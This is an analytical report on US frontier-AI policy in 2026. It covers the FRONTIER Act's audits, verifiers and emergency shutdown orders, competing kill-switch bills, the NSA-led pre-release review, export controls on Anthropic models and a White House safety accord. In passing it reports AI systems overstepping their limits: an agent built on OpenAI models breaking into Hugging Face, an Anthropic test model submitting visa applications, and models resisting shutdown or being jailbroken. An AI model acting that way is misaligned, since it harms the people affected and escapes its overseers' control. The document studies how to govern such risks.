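The bill treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

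Two years later, Alder's 36-month totals are $900 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending. As a large developer, it has 90 days to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor to check every year whether it is following the plan. It also sends the Under Secretary a summary every three months of the risks from using its own models internally. A violation can cost $1 million a day.

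Once the totals reach $7 billion and $15 billion, Alder has 90 days to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. Unlike the auditor, which only checks whether Alder keeps to its plan, the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time. Alder has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has 7 days to judge the fixes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must send the Under Secretary its response and publish a redacted copy of the report.

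A plan is good enough if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not define what counts as a benefit. Alder could argue that keeping ahead of China is one, and its verifier would then have to weigh a geopolitical advantage against a chance of mass death. Auditors have no special ability to make that judgment. The Under Secretary could presumably define benefits by regulation.

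The verifier has some reason to be strict, because it can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But Alder chooses its verifier, and people harmed in a catastrophe the verifier failed to foresee could sue it only for willful misconduct.

### Emergency orders

Suppose the verifier finds that Alder's newest model helps amateurs build a biological weapon, and that Alder's safeguards don't prevent it. If the verifier judges the danger imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the Under Secretary, decides what to do next.

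On March 1 the Secretary serves Alder with a provisional order to stop using and selling the model. The Secretary would normally have to give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. Alder has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15. By then the Secretary must either issue a final order with written findings or let Alder resume.

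A final order issued on April 15 would last 90 days, until July 14. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly for up to 90 days more, but only with a new finding each time. Alder could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where the judge would ask whether the Secretary had acted reasonably and lawfully, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. Before the final order, Alder could go to court only with a constitutional claim. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

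So the government could keep a model off the market for 45 days without having to defend the decision to a judge. That is a lot of power over one company, though it would usually affect the country's lead less. Forty-five days is about half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in early December, but the country would lose that much only if no other American developer was close behind Alder.

Surprisingly, this section would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who ignored the procedure would be acting against the will of Congress, the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

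The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the act, Anthropic could have sued if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for the block. But officials could have avoided this limit by giving another reason, such as a less immediate danger.

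### A stricter state rule, under a ceiling and under a floor

Suppose a state passes a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to its attorney general within 24 hours, instead of the 72 hours in the federal bill.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override that law. Section 9 forbids states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The state would keep much of its enforcement power, because its attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to Commerce and could sue a developer that missed the 72-hour deadline.

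The word "new" could mean obligations that states create after the act passes, which would leave SB 53 in place, or obligations beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports the second reading because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but a court would not have to follow the summary.

Section 9 also has no start date, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal safety plans, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. In the meantime, California couldn't enforce the equivalent parts of SB 53, and nothing would replace them. Blackburn objected to the 2025 moratorium for much the same reason, though this gap would be shorter. Congress could close it by delaying preemption until the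 federal rules were in force.

Second, the ban on state incident-reporting rules is broader than the federal duty to report, which covers only frontier models. The ban covers safety incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. A state might be unable to make the developer of a small medical model report a dangerous malfunction, even though the bill would not require a report either. A court might read the ban more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI".

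On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn section 9 into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that the bill would keep more protective state laws and preempt weaker ones, though Trahan had not released the full text. The 24-hour rule would survive, so Alder would have to report to the state within 24 hours and to Commerce within 72. California's 15-day deadline would presumably be preempted, but this would hardly matter to Alder because the Commerce deadline is shorter.

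A federal floor overrides only the state rules that are weaker than the federal one, so companies must still comply with the stricter ones. The extra compliance cost is probably small for incident reports. It could be much larger for a rule on how companies train models, because the strictest state could end up setting the rule for the whole country.

### Who would decide that a state rule is "more protective"

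The 24-hour example is easy because the two rules differ only in their deadlines. But suppose a state gave developers 15 days, longer than the federal bill allows, and also made them report near misses, which the federal bill doesn't cover. Someone comparing the rules one provision at a time could strike down the deadline and keep the duty to report near misses. Someone comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide which protects people better, and reasonable people could disagree.

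The bill as introduced doesn't assign anyone to settle disputes over state laws. If the revised text doesn't either, courts will have to settle them. A company would sue a state, or refuse to comply and wait for the state to sue. Different courts could reach different answers, and each case would be slow compared with AI development.

Congress could instead give the decision to the Under Secretary, which would be faster and more uniform. But the Under Secretary would work for the department that Trump ordered to list "onerous" state AI laws. Depending on its view of state regulation, an administration could find that few state rules were more protective or approve nearly all of them. Who decides could therefore matter as much to the states as whether the federal law is a floor or a ceiling.

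The best option is probably to define the term. Federal health privacy rules also leave "more stringent" state laws in place, and they define that phrase. A state law counts as more stringent if, for example, it gives patients greater access to their own records. For AI incidents, Congress could write that a state rule is more protective if it sets a shorter deadline, covers more incidents or applies to more developers, and that courts must judge each provision separately. According to Keith, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law, which could make such disputes rarer, and leave the remaining conflicts to ordinary preemption doctrine.

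### Three places to put the power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act has two main rivals on this question. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, H.R. 9917, on the same day (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The other is Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed in October that it was circulating. The account of that draft below relies mainly on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

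| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request |
| When | A catastrophe is imminent | A serious incident has already happened | A catastrophe is imminent |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or a loss of control without any such harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
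| Role of courts | Review after a final order | Review after an order | Approval before any order |
| Can other federal bodies act on the same danger? | No | Yes | No |
| State frontier laws | Overrides them in three areas | Leaves them alone | Overrides them in three areas |

Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered and would have no expiry date. A company that defied it could face a penalty of $20 million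 a day.

In some ways this bill is better suited to a fast emergency, since a model that resists being shut down might not have hurt anyone yet. But it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and counts any loss of control as a critical incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours.

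If Congress passed both bills as introduced, they would conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorizes federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe unless that law refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it. A developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the authority to issue it. The two departments could end up in court over jurisdiction while the model kept running.

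Commerce is the more practical choice. It houses CAISI, which already tests frontier models, and it would receive the verifiers' findings under the FRONTIER Act. The main worry is that Commerce also promotes American business, so its secretary might hesitate to shut down a leading company's product. Homeland Security has less of that conflict but would have to rely on other agencies for most of the information it needed.

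Anthropic's draft would not let Commerce stop a model without a judge. The argument for this is that an administration could otherwise use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic has had conflicts with the current administration. The Pentagon banned its products in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who accepts that such concerns could justify a weaker emergency power. Bullock still thinks the draft falls short of the FRONTIER Act on that power and on rulemaking.

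Requiring a court order need not cause much delay, since a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The test the judge applies matters more. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, Commerce would first have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He says the court would not defer to that explanation and would have to consider the harm to the developer. If he is right, the government could lose even when the danger was probably real. Bullock also objects that the outside evaluators would not need a government license, because he expects unlicensed evaluators to compete for customers by offering the easiest audits.

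On Calvin's reading, Anthropic's draft would also prevent states and their courts from suspending a model to avert a catastrophe, leaving that power to the federal government alone. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Critics argue that the draft is too weak to meet that condition. Anthropic later said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

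Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz may have a fourth proposal. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that they have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risk, but gives no details of who would hold power under it.

### What the sponsors say about American leadership

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) includes a statement from each of the bill's six sponsors. Obernolte said the bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". Trahan said it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, went furthest, saying that both innovation and guardrails were "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". The other three did not mention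 foreign competition. Scott Franklin of Florida wanted to spare startups from red tape, Scott Peters of California wanted to avoid a fifty-state patchwork of rules, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was concerned about the danger of the models.

None of the six named China or claimed that a state law had reduced the United States' lead. Industry advocates have linked state laws to competition with China much more directly. In December 2025, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI argued in Semafor's *Debatable* that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would hand American leadership in AI to China.

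The two groups want a national standard for different reasons. Leamer argues that regulation would make the country lose the race, and that Congress should remove most of it. The FRONTIER Act would add federal duties that go well beyond SB 53, including licensed verifiers and shutdown orders. Its sponsors therefore can't easily rely on the third premise of the race argument, that the rules now in force slow the country down. They could argue, perhaps correctly, that one demanding standard costs less than several lighter ones, but they offered no estimate.

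Their best argument for federal authority has little to do with China and would be just as good if the United States were five years ahead. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not stop at a state border, and no state has classified intelligence or a laboratory like CAISI. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith.

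### Which committee, and which majority

In the House, a bill goes to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject, so the choice of agency tends to decide which members of Congress will write and oversee the law. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to notify House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce and both Judiciary committees of an emergency order, but not the committees on homeland security, intelligence and the armed forces.

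Saxena found that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, and any of them could have delayed it. Splitting it up partly solved this. In July the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package in December. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that he and Trahan sit on the relevant Energy and Commerce subcommittee but have no leadership role on the full committee, so they couldn't schedule the hearing themselves.

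A committee devoted to AI could reduce these delays. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee, which one chamber sets up for a particular subject. Incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, with members from both chambers, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

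The chairs would lose power only if the new committee could send bills to the floor, which select and joint committees usually can't do. A committee without that power could hold hearings and build expertise, but the same chairs would still decide what happened to the FRONTIER Act. A third new body, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, is open to both parties and has no formal power. Its more than two dozen House members want to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

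The November 2026 elections changed the politics of preemption. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. She would make federal standards a floor, broaden incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post, says he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. He wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the current session ends.

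A floor should pass the new House easily. In the Senate, Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, which may be possible because some Republicans have favored a floor. In Semafor's December 2025 debate, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming supported a national minimum that would let states "go further". Trump is the harder obstacle. He asked for a single standard to replace state rules and could veto a law that preserved the strictest of them. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A federal floor is therefore still not likely in the next two years, though the election made a federal ceiling very unlikely over the same period.

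In the meantime, the states keep their authority over frontier developers, and many may use it. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. At the December 1 panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress begins.

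## Government review of frontier models before release

While members of Congress argued over who should be able to stop a dangerous model, the Trump administration set up its own review of new models without a statute. NIST, the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 Trump gave the most important decision in the new process to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The dispute was among executive branch officials, who all said they were protecting the country, and no state lost any authority.

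### The order that Trump scrapped in May

Anthropic had called its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public, which partly inspired the first draft of an executive order, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). A White House team spent months negotiating the draft and consulted industry executives, Mint reported. A May version seen by CNN gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, a CNN report carried in Style Magazine.

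Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives but called off the event a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

David Sacks had persuaded him in a last-minute phone call. Sacks had already left his job as White House AI adviser for a seat on the president's council of science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Other technology leaders reportedly called too (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were caught off guard and unhappy, according to Mint. Bessent feared that attackers using AI could severely disrupt the banking system.

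It is unclear whether the May draft would have made its 90-day testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the testing as mandatory, but The Philadelphia Inquirer described a voluntary collaboration. The Inquirer's account is more likely, because companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had planned to send executives to the signing, and a mandatory review would have needed a statute to authorize it.

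On Monday, June 1, cabinet officials and senior advisers met and revived the order. Trump signed it the next day without a ceremony, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30. An adviser who no longer worked on AI policy day to day had stopped months of staff work with one call, and a single meeting restored most of it. Making policy by executive order carries this risk because the last person to speak to the president can change it.

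### How the review works

Order 14409 sets out a process with four steps, here following the official text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
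3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which would include operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days for this review come before the developer shares the model with its first outside partners, which may be months before the public release. News reports often described it instead as a review in the 30 days before public release.

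Several agencies share the work, with unequal power.

| Official or agency | Part in the review under Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered |
| Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Build the test and design the voluntary framework |
| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Consulted on the test, the framework and each decision about a model |
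| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted on the test, the framework and each decision about a model |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Consulted on the test and the framework only |

Trump did not name CAISI in the order, and NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about a particular model. In practice CAISI stayed involved, and its head, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in June, as was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Sources told Axios that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

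The Congressional Research Service found that the agencies' roles in the technical work were unclear and that Trump had provided no new money. Treasury, for example, had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days but had not specifically requested funds for it.

The arrangement is voluntary. A developer can decline to ask whether its model is covered, refuse access, or release the model right after a worrying test result. The NSA's threshold only determines which models the government would like to see first, and is not a safety standard that a model can fail.

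Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach and called the order "a step in the right direction", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The clause mostly restates existing law, since an executive order can't create a licensing power that Congress has not granted. It also applies only to the review. In another section, Trump left intact the authority that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

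### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. In a statement quoted by LBC, the company said new releases of frontier models would essentially stop if Commerce applied the same standard to everyone.

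The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis is a 2018 export-control statute. That statute lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly. The statute would fit a concern about biological weapons better than one about hacking.

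In late June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of approved organizations, and on June 30, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the administration had disclaimed any licensing requirement four weeks earlier. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would give federal testers its future frontier models before release. It also cites a Politico report that, before the controls, the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

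OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers that same month because the government asked it to, so no order was needed. Sobhan (2026) also reported the request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Developers can legally refuse a review, but they know what happened to Anthropic, so the review is less voluntary than the order's text suggests. The government still can't dependably block a release, because export controls only restrict access by foreigners. A company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would be more direct, and would include deadlines and a role for a judge.

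### Security as an argument for delay and against it

Trump, Sacks and much of the industry mainly wanted to avoid delay. AI companies told CNN they wanted a shorter review because models develop quickly, and industry representatives argued that a long one would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The law firm Fenwick warned businesses that even a 30-day window could delay their access to new capabilities (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

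The 90-day draft gave critics a reasonable case. Delaying every American release by the full 90 days would have used up about three quarters of the four-month lead that Epoch AI measured for early 2026. A 30-day delay would use up about a quarter.

Those are upper limits, however, because a government can test a model while its developer is still testing it, which may not delay the release at all. During a review, the developer can also use the model internally, including to build the next one, while Chinese companies can't train on its answers until they have access to it. A review would therefore delay customer access and revenue much more than research.

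Bessent's side argued that the models themselves were the threat. If a new model can find flaws in a bank's software, releasing it before the bank has fixed them helps attackers, whichever country built the model. On this view, the review is part of competing with China because it gives the government and critical industries time to repair their systems. The White House made both arguments. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed stronger cybersecurity and global leadership in AI as aims of the same order.

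Delay can hurt defenders as well. The government can review a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it, so a bank or power company that wants to search its own systems for flaws could have to wait. Axios reported in June that China was moving closer to a competitor to Mythos. If attackers will soon be able to download something similar, each week that American defenders wait for the better model matters. The agencies could shorten the wait by finishing early or by giving some partners access during the review.

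Neither side disputed that the lead matters or that the country could lose it, but they disagreed about whether a few weeks of lead were worth more than a few weeks of preparation. The answer depends on how many serious flaws testers find in that time and how fast anyone can fix them. The government has published neither figure. The clearest delay to an American model in the public record is the 18 days that export controls, rather than the review, kept Fable 5 off the market.

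### The confidential framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details when the White House invited them to a briefing a few days later. Semafor also pointed out that companies that were not briefed would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the terms.

The White House did not publish the framework. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but the public does not know what the government looked for or found.

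The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for publication. A nonprofit ethics watchdog sued the administration in federal court in Washington for failing to hand over information about what the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Even if the watchdog wins, it probably won't get the test itself, because federal law generally lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

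Trump ordered agencies to build a classified test, but he didn't order them to keep the framework's terms of participation secret. There may be good reasons to hide some terms, such as how the government stores an unreleased model. It is harder to see why the public can't know what participating companies agree to, who can see their models, or what happens if testers find something dangerous. Secrecy on those points also keeps the public from checking whether the government treats companies equally, which matters more after Commerce singled out Anthropic.

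### The request to keep new models from British testers

In September the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized by Mint. The British institute, founded in 2023, routinely tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. It had also worked with CAISI to assess the hacking ability of China's Kimi K3.

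A senior American official gave two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of US organizations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that he did not have access to it, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A British government spokesperson replied that no country can tackle the risks alone.

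The American reason makes sense for a short period. A model that can find unknown flaws in American software is sensitive even when an ally has it, and each additional copy or account is another thing to steal. But Britain runs much of the same software, so British defenders need the head start too. If American testing takes most of the time before release, the institute might get a model only days before the public does, and the developer would lose a second group of experts who might notice something the Americans missed.

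China's progress was not among the official's reasons. The race still had an effect, since officials who want to control who sees a model first will tend to rank even close allies behind their own agencies. The request has no legal force. Companies appear to follow it because they need to get along with the administration, which is also why they take part in the review.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

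On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" on the same day.) The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
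- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the team and the auditor

None of these layers is a government test. In June the administration wanted to examine the models itself, but by September it endorsed what Trump called "self-policing". The signatories wrote only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

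On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials meant to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group answers to Trump and Wiles, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four leaders is from Commerce, which houses CAISI and imposed the June export controls.

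The Force has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned the president's science advisers, presumably the council that Sacks had joined, to report on AI risk, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of models. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

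Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That same week, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not say what the penalty would be, and the Force has no power of its own to impose one. California, by contrast, can already penalize a large frontier developer under its disputed law for failing to report a critical incident on time.

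Ferguson may be the exception, because he could try to enforce parts of the accord through the FTC. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and never arranges one could be deceiving its customers, though a case based on a vague promise in a one-page document would be difficult.

On December 3, members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for adopting internal controls by December 31. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees aim to meet by the same date.

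Two months after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable, and the Force had produced a charter and a request for a report. None of the deadlines had arrived yet. The order of the dates is a little odd, because the companies could hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The six companies at the meeting did not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer, though Americans can download the best Chinese models.

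### A civilian tester or an intelligence agency

The NSA has advantages in testing models' hacking ability. It knows how foreign governments break into networks and which American systems are weak, and it can compare a model's work with secret attacks. CAISI can't match that without the NSA's help. But Trump made hacking ability the only basis for designating a model as covered. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The NSA has no obvious advantage in judging that risk, or in judging whether a model will obey its operators.

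The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, some NSA staff may want to exploit the flaw rather than have it fixed. Putting the clearinghouse for flaws under Treasury helps somewhat, but the NSA could still see a flaw first. CAISI has a different conflict. It belongs to a department that promotes American business, so it might be slow to report that an American company's best product is dangerous.

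Some secrecy makes a test better, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, and a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers. But CAISI publishes models' scores on its private programming test without revealing the questions. The NSA could publish a similar summary of how a model did, but so far it has not been required to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they rely on the Pentagon, the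 NSA's parent department, rather than on AI developers for money. They would be good at catching technical errors but less likely to challenge a decision the department wanted.

CAISI is also easier to hold accountable than the NSA. If CAISI publishes a bad evaluation, independent researchers can criticize it and members of Congress can question officials about it in an open hearing. Members of the intelligence committees can question the NSA, but mostly in closed hearings. A company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model may struggle to contest the result, since it may not see the evidence. The same accountability problem arises with incident reports, which under the Force's plan would go to a system built by the Department of War. That department buys AI models and has been in a dispute with Anthropic over their military use.

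A civilian agency is probably the better choice to run the review, with the NSA doing the classified hacking tests. CAISI already has relationships with developers, tests for more than one kind of danger and is used to publishing. Commerce would need a formal say in which models are covered, which Trump could arrange by amending a few lines of his order. A lasting arrangement would need a statute, because he or a later president could amend the order again.

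The case for having the NSA review frontier models would be much stronger if hacking were the only serious risk, or if CAISI kept losing technical staff. A closer race with China makes a fast and competent review more valuable, but it doesn't determine which agency should do the review. An intelligence agency isn't necessarily faster, and the administration has not published any evidence that the NSA would finish sooner than CAISI.

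## AI chip sales to China: the Commerce Department and Congress

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. A year later, leaders of both parties in Congress were preparing to limit chip sales through the annual defense bill. Members of Congress cited the AI race as a reason to take authority from Trump, who had used the same reason to take authority from the states. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the main Senate bill, said the winner of the race "will determine the future of global military superiority", according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

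### How the executive got the licensing power

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress has handed most decisions about exports to the president. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defense bill. Under the act, the president controls exports of civilian products that have military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses licenses. Officials must restrict exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military, but must also consider the effect on the American economy. These aims are broad enough that one administration could refuse to let a chip go to China, the next could approve it, and both could plausibly say they were following the act.

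Outsiders have few ways to check these decisions. Congress exempted the decisions from most of the court review that agencies usually face, and license applications are confidential. A congressional committee can obtain the applications, but it can publish them only if it decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

One of the orders in the 2026 records was for 75,000 H200s that Nvidia wanted to sell to Alibaba. An order like that normally goes through these steps:

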